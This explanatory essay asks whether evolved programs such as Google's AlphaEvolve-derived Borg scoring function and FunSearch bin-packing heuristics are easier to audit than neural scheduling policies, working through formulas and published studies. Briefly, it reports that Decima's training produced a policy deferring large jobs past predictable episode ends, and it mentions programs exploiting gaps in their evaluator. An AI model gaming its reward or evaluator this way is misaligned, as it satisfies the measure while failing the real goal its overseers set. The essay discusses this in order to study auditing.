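# Are readable evolved programs easier to audit than neural policies?

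## What is being compared, and what is claimed?

Computer systems make many small decisions that nobody watches, such as which request to serve next or which file to drop from a full cache. They make these decisions by following a policy, which is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Engineers long wrote policies by hand, but more recently they have also used optimizers to produce them. Reinforcement learning produces a neural network, which encodes the policy in thousands or millions of numerical weights, while program search produces source code. People who build program-search systems often argue that code is safer to deploy because engineers can audit it, which means they can read it, test it, prove properties of it and trace its faults.

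The rule that ranks machines for an incoming job in a data centre is a small policy. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the cluster manager that Google uses to run hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. Each job requests a certain amount of processor time and memory. Borg finds the machines that could take the job, and the rule ranks them. A bad ranking strands resources. For example, a machine may run out of memory while half its processors sit idle, so no further job fits. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the rule takes the job's processor and memory requirements and the machine's free processor and memory capacity, and returns a score. Other objectives aside, the job goes to the machine with the highest score.

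### How reinforcement learning makes a neural policy

Engineers create a neural policy by specifying a goal and a training environment, and training produces the rule. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to a problem close to Borg's. Its scheduler, Decima, assigns free workers in a data-processing cluster to particular stages of jobs.

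Decima trained in a simulator. At each decision the network takes in figures such as the number of tasks left in a stage and their average duration. It computes a score for every stage that could run next, converts the scores into probabilities, and the scheduler draws a stage accordingly. The simulator then returns a penalty, equal to the number of jobs in the system multiplied by the seconds since the last decision. Ten jobs in the system for three seconds cost 30 points. At the end of a simulated run the training algorithm adjusts all the weights, written θ, together:

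$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_k, a_k)\,(R_k - b_k)$$

π is the probability the network gave action *a* in state *s* at step *k*, *R* is the total reward from that step onward (penalties count as negative rewards), *b* is the average total from the same point in other runs, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient term gives the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. If *R* is higher than *b*, the weights move in that direction, and if it is lower, they move the other way. After a great many runs, Decima cut average job completion time on a 25-machine cluster by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned rules.

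Decima's finished policy is fully open to inspection. Its 12,736 weights would fill some thirty printed pages at 400 to the page, and the arithmetic that combines them is ordinary, but none of them stands for anything a scheduling engineer would recognise. The network first condenses each stage into a short list of intermediate values, and training alone determines what those values represent. The same weights are used for every job and every stage. The policy may prefer short jobs, but no particular weight encodes that preference. The training objective rewards low penalties and gives no credit for legible parts.

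While developing Decima, Mao and colleagues found that when practice runs ended at a predictable time, training could produce a policy that put off certain large jobs until the end, where no further penalty applied. A live cluster keeps running, so some of those jobs would wait forever. The policy contained no line the researchers could correct, so they fixed the fault by changing the training to end practice runs at random times.

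### One round of program evolution

Program evolution starts from code that runs, even if it performs poorly. For Borg, this was the scoring function then in production. Engineers mark the part of the file that the search may change and supply an evaluator, which is fixed code that runs and scores each candidate. Borg's evaluator was a simulator that used historical snapshots of workloads and capacity across Google's fleet.

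AlphaEvolve, the system that Novikov and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, then repeats a cycle. A controller draws a parent program from a database, along with a few other past programs as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A large language model, the proposer, returns an edit that specifies existing lines to find and new lines to replace them. The controller applies the edit and passes the child program to the evaluator. Users can order the tests from easy to hard, so that broken candidates drop out before they use much computing time. The child and its score go into the database, and the next draw favours strong programs while keeping some variety.

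AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used much the same cycle. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, typically put two past programs in each prompt and drew on the order of a million samples from the language model. They kept the programs in separate populations, or islands. Every four hours they emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each from a copy of the best program on a surviving island. The language model stayed frozen, so only the stock of programs improved. The method is now a commercial product. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, reported in July that customers provide a baseline algorithm and define how to score its successors.

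The proposer is also a neural network, far larger than Decima and no easier to read. But the argument for evolved programs does not require anyone to understand the proposer, which is used only during the search. The function deployed in Borg gives the same score for the same four inputs whoever or whatever wrote it, and an engineer can check what a line does without knowing why the model suggested it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected little insight from their model and treated it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea.

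An auditor can check the code without trusting the opaque model that proposed it, but this is less true of the prose around the code. People added the comments by hand in the bin-packing program that Romera-Paredes and colleagues printed as an example. In other systems, the model writes the explanations. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) describes evolved programs that come with natural-language rationales. Relying on such a rationale means trusting the model again, so an auditor has to check it against the code.

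### The claim and its history

The claim is best known from a sentence about Borg. Novikov and colleagues write that Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which trains a many-layered neural policy, because the code performed better and had clear advantages in "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". They call these qualities essential for a mission-critical system. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), attributes the same four advantages to "human-readable code".

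Google's evolved function, only a few lines long, beat the production rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and Google rolled it out to the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results, showing that the function recovers on average 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 it had been in production for more than a year.

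That 0.7% is a gain over the old hand-written rule, though, not over a neural policy. Novikov and colleagues give no figures for the neural approach they rejected, and they do not describe its network, its training, or what anyone did to check it. An earlier Google DeepMind post, *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023), reports that in experimental trials on Borg, AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning system best known for board games, cut the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19%. This does not show that Google gave up a great deal of efficiency for readable code, because the 19% is a best case, as a share of the underused hardware, while the 0.7% is an average, as a share of the whole fleet. The two savings would be equal if underused hardware made up about 3.7% of the fleet, but neither document gives that proportion. Novikov and colleagues also do not identify AlphaZero as the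 system they passed over. A progress report a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), calls the evolutionary system a core component of Google's infrastructure, but it has no new Borg figure and no comparison with a neural policy.

The sentence gives the reasons of the team that built the winning system. It deserves some weight because Google relied on that choice across its whole fleet. But outsiders have to take the performance claim on trust, and nobody reports having measured the four other qualities the sentence names.

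The idea is older than AlphaEvolve. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched a small, purpose-built programming language for a program that imitated it. They called neural policies black boxes and their own programs "human-readable by construction", but acknowledged that interpretability is qualitative and hard to demonstrate by experiment. Later work made the same claim but searched for programs differently. According to *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), language models replaced the hand-designed methods that earlier researchers had used to propose programs.

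FunSearch brought the claim to a much wider public, in a form that is easy to misremember. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that its programs tend to be interpretable, in that they are easier to read than a list of numbers. The list was the raw answer to a mathematical problem, in one case more than 200,000 vectors, which a few lines of code could generate. This is a different comparison from the one between programs and neural policies. They separately argued that code is easier to deploy than neural networks, which typically need specialised hardware and are notoriously hard to verify against a design specification. In the accompanying blog post, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) linked the two points more closely, describing code "that can be easily inspected and deployed".

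Recent papers mostly assume that programs are easier to interpret than neural policies. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) describes neural policies as hard to interpret and verify, and reports that evolved code is significantly more interpretable. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) is more careful, describing programmatic policies as "intuitively" more interpretable.

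### Where the claim can break

Getting from "this policy is source code" to "this policy is safer" takes several steps, and any one of them can fail even if the others hold.

1. The code has to be short. FunSearch pushes in that direction, since its sampling favours shorter programs among those with equal scores. In AlphaEvolve simplicity is an optional criterion, which a user can add by having a language model grade it. Novikov and colleagues present it as an advance that AlphaEvolve evolves up to hundreds of lines where FunSearch managed 10 to 20.

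2. People have to understand it. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, evolve factory scheduling programs without any language model, and one of their results fits in five lines. It computes a weighted sum of five measures of the shop floor, with coefficients such as 0.79 and −1.84, and if the sum is positive it applies one standard dispatching rule. Otherwise a second weighted sum picks between two more. Every symbol has a plain meaning. Whether a shift manager could predict which rule will apply on a busy afternoon is much less clear. Even the ranking of policy types is unsettled: in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), decision trees came out as more interpretable than small neural networks when the measure was running time, but the networks could come out ahead when it was size.

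3. Understanding has to expose the faults that matter. Some faults are visible in the text, such as a division by a quantity that can reach zero. Others lie in the fit between the program and the world. A scoring function tuned to last year's mix of jobs may be perfectly lucid and still wrong for this year's, and the same goes for a program that exploits a gap in its evaluator, if the reader does not know about the gap.

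4. Engineers have to be able to fix what they find. Here code has an obvious attraction, since changing a line is quicker than retraining a network. But the edited program is one that the search never scored. In a program like the one from Hu and colleagues, the coefficients were tuned together, and a change to one shifts the point at which a whole branch takes over. The repair needs a fresh round of testing, which may cost little or a great deal depending on the evaluator.

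5. The result has to be safer than a neural policy that engineers have checked by other means. They can test a network on millions of simulated cases, fence it in with hard limits, prove some properties of it if it is small enough, or fit a decision tree to its behaviour and read that. Borg itself supplies an example of a fence. The evolved function only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, and Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction" for that reason. The protection comes from the filter in front of the function, and it would hold just as well with a neural network doing the ranking.

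## What can an engineer learn by reading a short evolved program?

The function that Google deployed in Borg is short enough to work through by hand, and Novikov and colleagues print all of it. For each machine it computes two shares: *c*, the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m*, the share of its free memory. The score is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

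### Working through the Borg function

Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it.

| Free on the machine | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 40 CPUs, 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.25 | −4.75 |
| 40 CPUs, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | −2.2 |

The job goes to the machine with the highest score, which here is the one with 40 CPUs and 160 GB free. The machine with 40 CPUs and 40 GB free ranks last, even though it has more of both resources than the machine with 8 CPUs and 32 GB free.

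The two fractions explain why. Dividing *m* by *c* compares the job's memory per CPU with the machine's free memory per CPU. The job needs 4 GB per CPU and the lopsided machine has only 1 GB free per CPU, so the ratio is 4, and adding its inverse, ¼, gives the 4.25 in the table. When job and machine match, both fractions equal 1 and their sum is 2, the lowest it can be. A matched job also leaves the machine's ratio of free memory to free CPUs unchanged. The small machine would have 4 CPUs and 16 GB left, which is still 4 GB per CPU. The lopsided machine would have 36 CPUs and 24 GB left, so it would be closer to running out of memory while many of its CPUs are still free.

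The other part of the formula, *c* + *m*, is smaller on machines with more room, so the emptiest of several equally well-matched machines scores highest. This part can never exceed 2, whereas the penalty for a mismatch has no upper limit. A perfectly matched machine never scores below −4, even if the job fills it completely. A machine whose free memory per CPU differs from the job's by a factor of more than 2 + √3, about 3.7, always scores below −4, however much room it has, and so always ranks below a perfectly matched one. An engineer can derive this by hand from the printed formula, and it holds for every possible job and machine.

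The formula is also symmetrical in *c* and *m*, so it weights a share of memory the same as a share of processor time. If memory became the scarcer resource across the fleet, an engineer who had read the function would know that it doesn't adjust for that.

### A misleading name and a missing case

The code calls the two shares `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, though a residual is normally what is left over. An engineer who trusted the names would take *c* + *m* as a penalty on leftover room and conclude that the rule packs machines tightly, which is the reverse of what it does. The engineer can catch this mistake by reading the lines that compute the shares, which divide what the job requires by what the machine has free. Novikov and colleagues' heat map of the function doesn't help, because its axes are labelled with the same words.

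A reader can also find, within a minute, a case that the function does not cover. If a job asks for no CPU, *c* is zero and *m*/*c* divides by zero. A job that asks for no memory causes the same problem. In Python, the language of the printed version, dividing by zero normally stops the program with an error. Novikov and colleagues do not say how the production system handles such jobs. Borg may never receive one, or other code may catch it first.

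Jobs close to that edge are also worth checking. For a job that requests 16 GB and a hundredth of a CPU, *m*/*c* is 400 on the small machine, so large that *c* + *m* hardly matters. The rule in effect picks whichever machine has the most free memory per CPU. A tester who sampled only typical jobs might never see this.

An engineer cannot tell from the code why the rule works well at Google. Best fit, a textbook heuristic for packing items into bins, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. The Borg function does the opposite among well-matched machines. That could help if most jobs are small and hurt if many large jobs need a nearly empty machine, so its effect depends on which jobs arrive and how long they stay. This information was in the workload snapshots that the simulator used, but it is not in the function. The formula also doesn't show why its four terms should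 carry equal weight. The evidence for the rule comes from the simulator and from measurements across the fleet, and engineers could have gathered the same kind of evidence for a neural policy.

The function is only part of Borg's ranking. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes another algorithm deployed on Borg, which adds predictions of how long each virtual machine will run to an existing scoring function. It favours hosts whose virtual machines should all finish at about the same time, to create more empty machines. Where both rules apply, that aim conflicts with spreading jobs onto the emptiest machines, and an engineer would need the predictions as well as the formula to explain why a job was placed on a particular machine.

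### The same scorer as a neural network

Suppose Google had instead trained a small network on the same two inputs. An engineer could run it on a grid of 100 by 100 values and colour in the results, much as Novikov and colleagues did for the evolved function. If the network had learned the same rule, the map would show the same band of high scores where *c* equals *m*, brightest in the corner where both are small. The engineer could also deploy the grid as a lookup table in place of the network. With only two inputs, code has hardly any advantage over a network in showing what a policy does in general.

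Reading the code has an advantage at the edges of the input range, because the engineer can see exactly where the formula breaks down. Testing on a grid that starts at 1% would not show what happens at zero. A neural network has the advantage that it would not crash at zero, but it would still return some number, and the engineer would have to test whether that number made sense.

Code is also easier to change than a network. To make memory count for more, an engineer can replace *m* with 2*m* in the first part of the formula, knowing that every score will fall by exactly *m*. Retraining a network for the same shift may also change how it weighs other factors. An engineer could, however, add a check for jobs that request nothing before either the code or the network runs.

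Testing a network on a full grid of inputs becomes impractical as inputs are added. With 100 values per input, three inputs need a million evaluations and twenty need 10⁴⁰. Engineers can still plot slices, varying two inputs and fixing the rest, but a fault may lie in a combination that no slice passes through. In a program, they can see which inputs it uses. If it reads five of thirty, the other twenty-five never affect the result, which no number of spot checks on a network could establish. They can also see which inputs interact. In *c* + *m* each contributes separately, while in *m*/*c* the effect of one depends on the other. The advantage of code therefore grows with the number of inputs as long as the program stays short, but a program that makes good use of thirty inputs may not be short.

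Even a short program can be hard to follow if it resembles nothing the reader knows. In *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants*, Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2025) evolved functions with six inputs, most of them matrices. They were working with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something like a moving object from noisy measurements. At each step, the filter predicts the object's state, then corrects the prediction towards the latest measurement. The researchers made the noise lopsided, which breaks the filter's assumptions, and evolved replacements in two ways.

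A language-model search that had the textbook filter among its starting points produced a short function with a mean squared error of 0.56, compared with 1.62 for the textbook filter. Anyone who knows the original can read the new function as a list of changes, such as shrinking each correction by 15% and inflating the estimated uncertainty of the measurement. Saketos and colleagues conclude that the function gives more weight to its predictions and less to the measurements. It is hard to say, though, why the extra uncertainty should be 1.2 times the smallest entry in each row of the matrix that describes the object's motion.

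The other search rewired a small graph of operations such as matrix addition and inversion. Its function was just as short and nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.60, but Saketos and colleagues found it harder to interpret because it looks nothing like a Kalman filter. An engineer reading the printed listing can still see that none of the steps that compute the new estimate use the new measurement. This is very odd in a tracking program, and the engineer would want it explained before going any further.

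### Experts who improved what they read

The most favourable evidence comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where experts have improved short evolved programs by hand. In one small example, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, used FunSearch to look for pairs of permutations (reorderings of *n* objects) with a high value of a quantity called the d-invariant. A run at *n* = 11 produced a program of a few lines that scored 17. One of its lists started at *n*/3, rounded down. At *n* = 13 the same program scored only 13. A new run, starting from that program, changed *n*/3 to *n*/4 and scored 21.

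The mathematicians then tried other starting points by hand and found that the best choice was always 3. Both formulas had produced that number, since 11/3 and 13/4 both round down to 3. Each run had tested a single value of *n*, so a proportion of *n* that rounded down to 3 scored the same as the constant 3. With the constant written in, the program scored 2*n* − 5 at every size the data covered.

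In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used FunSearch to evolve programs that generate inputs on which well-known algorithms perform badly. They chose high-scoring programs with a visible structure, deleted every part whose removal did not lower the score, simplified the rest and tried to prove something about it. Sometimes they fed the simplified program back into the search. In the table, a higher number means a worse result for the algorithm being tested. Local search is a conventional method that adjusts lists of numbers directly.

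| Problem | Best known before | Local search | FunSearch | After the experts' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 |
| Knapsack | 2.0 | 1.93 | 646.92 | $n^{O(\sqrt{n})}$ |
| Hierarchical clustering | 1.0 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 |
| Gasoline problem | 2.0 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 |

In bin packing, FunSearch searched for inputs on which the best-fit heuristic does badly when items arrive in random order. The program it found listed fourteen items for bins of size 1: seven of 0.114, five of 0.08, one of 0.2 and one of 0.6. These fit in two bins if the 0.2 goes with the seven and the 0.6 with the five, but best fit almost always needs three. Nikoleit and colleagues noticed the repeated sizes and reduced the program to one line, with *a* items of size 1/*a* and *b* items of size 1/*b*.

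They then set *a* and *b* to consecutive whole numbers, *m* and *m* + 1. After scaling, each bin has capacity *m*(*m* + 1), and there are *m* items of size *m* + 1 and *m* + 1 items of size *m*. The items exactly fill two bins if each bin holds only one size. Because *m* and *m* + 1 have no common factor, no mixture of the two sizes fills a bin exactly, so once any bin contains both, a third bin is needed. In a long random sequence, best fit is nearly certain to mix them. The ratio is therefore at least 3/2, which is only slightly higher than 1.497, but the experts now had a proof and a reason for the result.

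Reading the code deserves only part of the credit. Local search had reached 1.478 with thirteen sizes, such as 0.003, 0.021 and 0.219, in which nobody could see a pattern. But FunSearch's pattern is as plain in the list of sizes its program produces as in the program itself. Programs can express repetition easily, so searching among them may have helped as much as the readability of the result.

The code mattered more in the knapsack problem, where each item has a weight and a profit. The search targeted an algorithm that adds items one at a time and keeps a list of every selection that no other selection beats on both weight and profit. Nobody had found a case in which this list was much longer partway through than at the end. One of FunSearch's programs built such a case from 27 items in eight groups. Each group had a comment giving its purpose, such as "to increase trade-offs". The experts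 deleted five groups, including the one with that comment. They rebuilt the rest from powers of two and proved that the gap can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of items. A bug in the search underestimated some of the list lengths, but the proof does not depend on those lengths.

The experts also reduced a long clustering program to three kinds of point, and used a variant of these to prove the first non-trivial bound for that problem. The gasoline problem asks where to place fuel canisters around a circular road so that a car needs the smallest possible tank. The evolved pattern for this problem disproved a conjecture that a certain algorithm is never worse than twice the optimum. The ratio reached 4.65 in the largest three-dimensional case they computed and seems to approach 6, but they could not prove that the trend continues.

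This is good evidence that experts can study a short program and learn something the search did not produce on its own. It is weaker evidence about auditing policies. Nikoleit and colleagues could set aside programs full of hard-coded constants, which gave them little insight, but an auditor has to assess whichever program is up for deployment. Their programs also generate test cases rather than make decisions in a running system. They did try one decision task, choosing which page to evict from a computer's memory, and FunSearch kept returning to a heuristic that people already knew. Their deletion method would still carry over to policies, because an engineer can remove a line, rerun the evaluator and see whether the line made a difference.

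### How AlphaEvolve's users make sense of its output

AlphaEvolve's programs are often much longer, and their readability depends partly on what users ask for. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran it on 67 mathematical problems. They mostly evolved search procedures that had a fixed time to find a good object, and these programs were not easy to interpret. For some problems they instead asked for a program that would build a good answer at any size, and several of these programs produced constructions they could study. When they wanted interpretable programs that worked across many sizes, they gave AlphaEvolve only its best earlier solutions for small cases. One of its constructions used surfaces so complicated that a second AI system had difficulty analysing them. The mathematicians switched to simpler surfaces by hand and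 got a better result.

Ellenberg and colleagues had a similar experience when they moved from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve. The winning program was long, and much of it was unnecessary. They isolated the small part that mattered, which amounts to writing a number in binary and reversing the digits. Within a few days they could explain why this worked, and they proved it for every *n* that is a power of two. Other mathematicians have since built on the result, and *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) contains a new proof of it. Ellenberg and colleagues do not present this as typical. They write that the small improvements such searches usually yield tend to be hard to interpret, and they still cannot satisfactorily explain why one record-breaking set of points from FunSearch is so large. Nobody has published an explanation of the Borg function's success either, although its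 formula is easy to follow.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest look at what users do day to day. Over three months, 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments on problems of their own choosing. The researchers, who all worked for the company that built the system, interviewed the mathematicians and analysed their messages and logs. The mathematicians seldom judged progress by reading code, since a program could run to more than 1,000 lines. Instead, they watched the chart of scores and looked at the objects the programs produced, often as pictures. They also used short AI-written summaries to decide which programs to examine more closely. One participant could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Some kept experiments running in the hope of finding simpler solutions.

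Some of these mathematicians rarely write code, and they can check a mathematical object without knowing how a program arrived at it. Software engineers responsible for a scheduler might well read more of the code. But an engineer could also have scores, plots and summaries for a neural policy. Bäuerle and colleagues recommend giving outputs and pictures more prominence in such tools, because users found them quicker to take in than code.

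Gergely Bérczi's *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which came out of the same study, lists three jobs that AlphaEvolve leaves to the mathematician: designing a score that reflects the real goal, interpreting the results, and proving that they hold beyond the cases tested. Better tools may help with interpretation. *EvoMaestro* (2026) reports interviews with eight domain experts, who found program evolution hard to understand and steer, and presents an interface that lets users inspect a search at several levels and intervene in it. In a 12-person trial, participants rated the interface easier to understand than the alternative and reported less mental effort. Those ratings measure how well participants felt they understood the search, and the paper leaves checking whether the tool's generated explanations are correct to future work.

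## Does being able to read a program mean understanding it?

A program is readable if an engineer can follow every line, but that engineer may still be unable to predict what it will do. Researchers call a policy simulatable if a person can work out from the policy itself what it will do in a given case. Even an engineer who can do this may not know why the policy's rules work, and an auditor needs to know why in order to say when they will stop working.

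The Borg function is easy to follow but still unexplained. The hypercube program that AlphaEvolve found was also easy to follow but at first unexplained. One of the mathematicians who worked on it writes in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) that it performed well "but we didn't understand why".

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) used their expertise in scheduling to try to work out what three short evolved heuristics do and why each one beats the textbook method.

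### A heuristic that can be understood from its code

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each one into a bin before the next arrives. All the bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. The evolved programs work much like the Borg function. They score every bin with room for the item, including empty ones, and put the item in the bin with the highest score, or the first such bin if there is a tie. The usual baseline is best fit, which always picks the fullest bin with room.

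Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to evolve the c12 heuristic, which is for bins of capacity 150 and items with whole-number sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100. Its score for a bin depends only on how much space the item would leave there.

| Space left after placing the item | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
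| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when three bins have 45, 55 and 65 units free. Placing it would leave 5, 15 or 25 units, which c12 scores 2, 0.97 and 0.99, so c12 chooses the bin with 45 free, as best fit would. Without that bin, best fit would choose the bin with 55 free and c12 the one with 65. If only the bin with 55 free were open, c12 would start a new bin, because an empty bin would have 110 units left and score 0.99.

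No item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15 can never be filled. A gap of 5 can't be filled either, but it wastes less space, and a gap of 25 can still take another item. The heuristic therefore places an item only where it will leave a small gap or one large enough for another item.

Even here, a reader could mistake the scores between 0.9 and 0.98 for a finely graded preference. These scores never affect the program's decisions, because an empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99. Herrmann and Pallez point out that ten lines of the program could be removed without changing its decisions. To see this, the reader has to know that the surrounding code always offers an empty bin, which the function does not show.

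They then wrote a smoother version, which uses best fit when the gap would be under 7 and otherwise takes the first bin in which the gap would be over 21. In 1,000 tests with 500 items each, it used exactly as many bins as c12 68.8% of the time and never differed by more than one bin. Both used about 2% fewer bins than best fit on average.

Knowing why c12 works also helps predict when it will not. Starting a new bin early helps only if enough items follow to fill it. With fewer than 90 items, c12 did worse on average than best fit. An engineer who could only trace the scores would have had no reason to expect that.

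### A heuristic that needed experiments

FunSearch produced c14 for bins of capacity 100 and items that follow a Weibull distribution, here a roughly bell-shaped curve with an average of about 40 and few items below 20. The program is only a few lines long. For an item of size *s* and a bin with *b* units free, it first computes

$$f = \frac{(c-b)^2}{s} + b^2\left(\frac{1}{s^2} + \frac{1}{s^3}\right)$$

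where *c* is the free space in the emptiest bin, normally 100. It then makes this number negative for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. A reader who stopped there could describe the rule easily: use a bin that fits exactly if there is one, and otherwise nearly always start a new bin. But the last step subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

To see the effect of that subtraction, suppose an item of size 20 arrives and the open bins have 30, 50 and 90 units free. The table gives the final scores for the same bins in two different orders.

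| Free space in the bin | *f* | Final score, order 30, 50, 90, empty | Final score, order 50, 30, 90, empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 247.4 | −247.4 | −115.8 |
| 50 | 131.6 | 115.8 | −131.6 |
| 90 | 26.3 | 105.3 | 221.1 |
| 100 (empty) | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the bins are listed in one order, the item goes into the bin with 50 free, and when they are listed in the other, it goes into the bin with 90 free. A bin scores high if it is fairly empty or if its neighbour in the list is fairly full, though the neighbour's fullness has no obvious bearing on where the item should go.

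Anyone with a calculator can therefore predict what c14 will do in a single case, but it is much harder to say what it does in general. Herrmann and Pallez write that reading the code helped them only as far as the subtraction, and that after that they had to run experiments. They noticed that c14 resembled worst fit, which puts each item into the emptiest bin already in use, so they ran both rules on 50,000 items and compared each choice. When both rules used an old bin, they usually picked the same one. But c14 often started a new bin when worst fit did not, mostly when the item would have left less than about 20 units free in the bin worst fit chose.

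In the resulting description, c14 puts an item in a bin that it fits exactly, if there is one. Otherwise it follows worst fit, choosing the bin with the most space, as long as that would leave a gap of more than about 20. If no bin would leave that much, it starts a new one. The number 20 does not appear in the code, and c14 departs noticeably from this description.

Herrmann and Pallez needed several rounds of experiments and published only the successful ones. They argue that they would have had to do the same with a complete black box. They are right about the method, because comparing a policy's choices with those of a known rule works just as well on a neural network.

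Their definition of interpretability is less convincing. They start from earlier research, which calls a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. They then apply a much harder test by asking whether someone who read the code could have predicted that the heuristic would beat best fit. The Borg function would probably fail this test too, because its advantage depends on jobs that a reader of the formula cannot see.

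The third heuristic comes from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which evolves a plain-language idea along with each program. It is for the same items as c14, but a bin's score does not depend on its neighbours. Herrmann and Pallez still found it hard to explain, especially a bonus of 0.5 for bins whose free space is more than four times the size of the item. A comment in the printed code calls this bonus a penalty on large bins, although it raises their score.

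Algebra gets a reader further with EoH than with c14. For items between 25 and 50 the bonus never applies, and unless the fit is nearly exact, the score comes down to

$$\frac{s\sqrt{b-s}}{b} + 0.3$$

Comparing this with the score of an empty bin shows that the heuristic reuses a bin only if the gap would be more than *s*²/(100 − *s*). An item of size 40 goes into a bin already in use if it would leave 0, 1 or at least 27 units free, and otherwise into a new one. So EoH also avoids awkward gaps. The code doesn't list them, but a reader can calculate them from it, which usually isn't possible from the text of a neural policy.

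### The simpler rule, and whether the code deserves the credit

Herrmann and Pallez turned the common principle into a rule with two numbers, *a* and *b*. If an item would leave a gap of at most *a* in some bin, the rule puts it in the fullest such bin. Otherwise, the rule uses first fit, best fit or worst fit to choose a bin where the gap would be larger than *b*. If there is no such bin, it starts a new one.

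For evenly spread items, the version with first fit, *a* = 5 and *b* = 24 used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 on average and 2.71% fewer than best fit. For the Weibull items, the version with worst fit, *a* = 1 and *b* = 21 beat c14 by 0.12%, EoH by 0.15% and best fit by 3.39%. The margins over c14 and EoH are very small. More importantly, a rule that takes three sentences to explain did at least as well as programs nobody could explain. All the experiments, including the search for the best values of *a* and *b*, took a few minutes on a laptop. Like the evolved programs, the rule is tuned to one distribution, but an engineer only has to change two numbers to adapt it to another.

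In this rule, *a* is the most space it will waste to finish a bin, and *b* is roughly the least space worth keeping open. Knowing this, an engineer can construct a bad case without running anything. If all the items are smaller than *b*, the rule abandons bins that still have *b* units free, and can need *c*/(*c* − *b*) times as many bins as necessary, where *c* is the capacity. With a capacity of 150 and *b* = 24, that is about 19% more bins than necessary.

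A defender of FunSearch can reply that readability helped here as intended, since the search produced readable programs and experts studied them and came up with something better. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had proposed this process, and had noticed that several of their heuristics use the fullest bins only when the fit is very tight. Herrmann and Pallez accept that their study seems to support the process, but add that the pattern came from observing the programs' behaviour and was not explicit in the code.

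That is true of c14 but hardly of c12. Both 7 and 21 appear in c12's code, and the two-parameter rule with first fit is c12 with the useless lines removed and the thresholds retuned. The code therefore deserves much of the credit in c12's case. It may also have helped with c14, since researchers who have seen one program reject medium-sized gaps have some idea what to look for in another.

Herrmann and Pallez also concede that it may have helped to know in advance that best fit could be beaten. The search contributed that knowledge, but the code didn't have to be readable for it to do so, since a neural policy that used 2% fewer bins would have shown the same thing.

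Researchers who use evolved programs as explanations sometimes choose a simpler program over the one with the best score. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes programs that AlphaEvolve evolved to predict how people and language models play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The researchers interpreted the behaviour by studying the simplest programs that fitted the data well. They measured simplicity by Halstead effort, which is calculated from the operators and operands in the code, and treated the programs only as hypotheses about how the players decide. This is sensible in science, where the goal is an explanation. But an engineer who deploys the best-scoring program and explains a simpler one has not explained the deployed program.

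### Testing understanding on people

Many papers call programs interpretable without testing that claim. Hu and colleagues, who evolved the factory scheduling program with weighted sums, support their claim with an example and an explanation written by ChatGPT. They also limited their programs to a depth of four, partly because large programs are hard for people to understand. *EvoSpeak* (2025) says that evolved scheduling formulas are often difficult for practitioners to interpret, and uses a language model to translate them into plain-language reports. A fluent report may help, but it doesn't show that the reader can predict what the formula will do.

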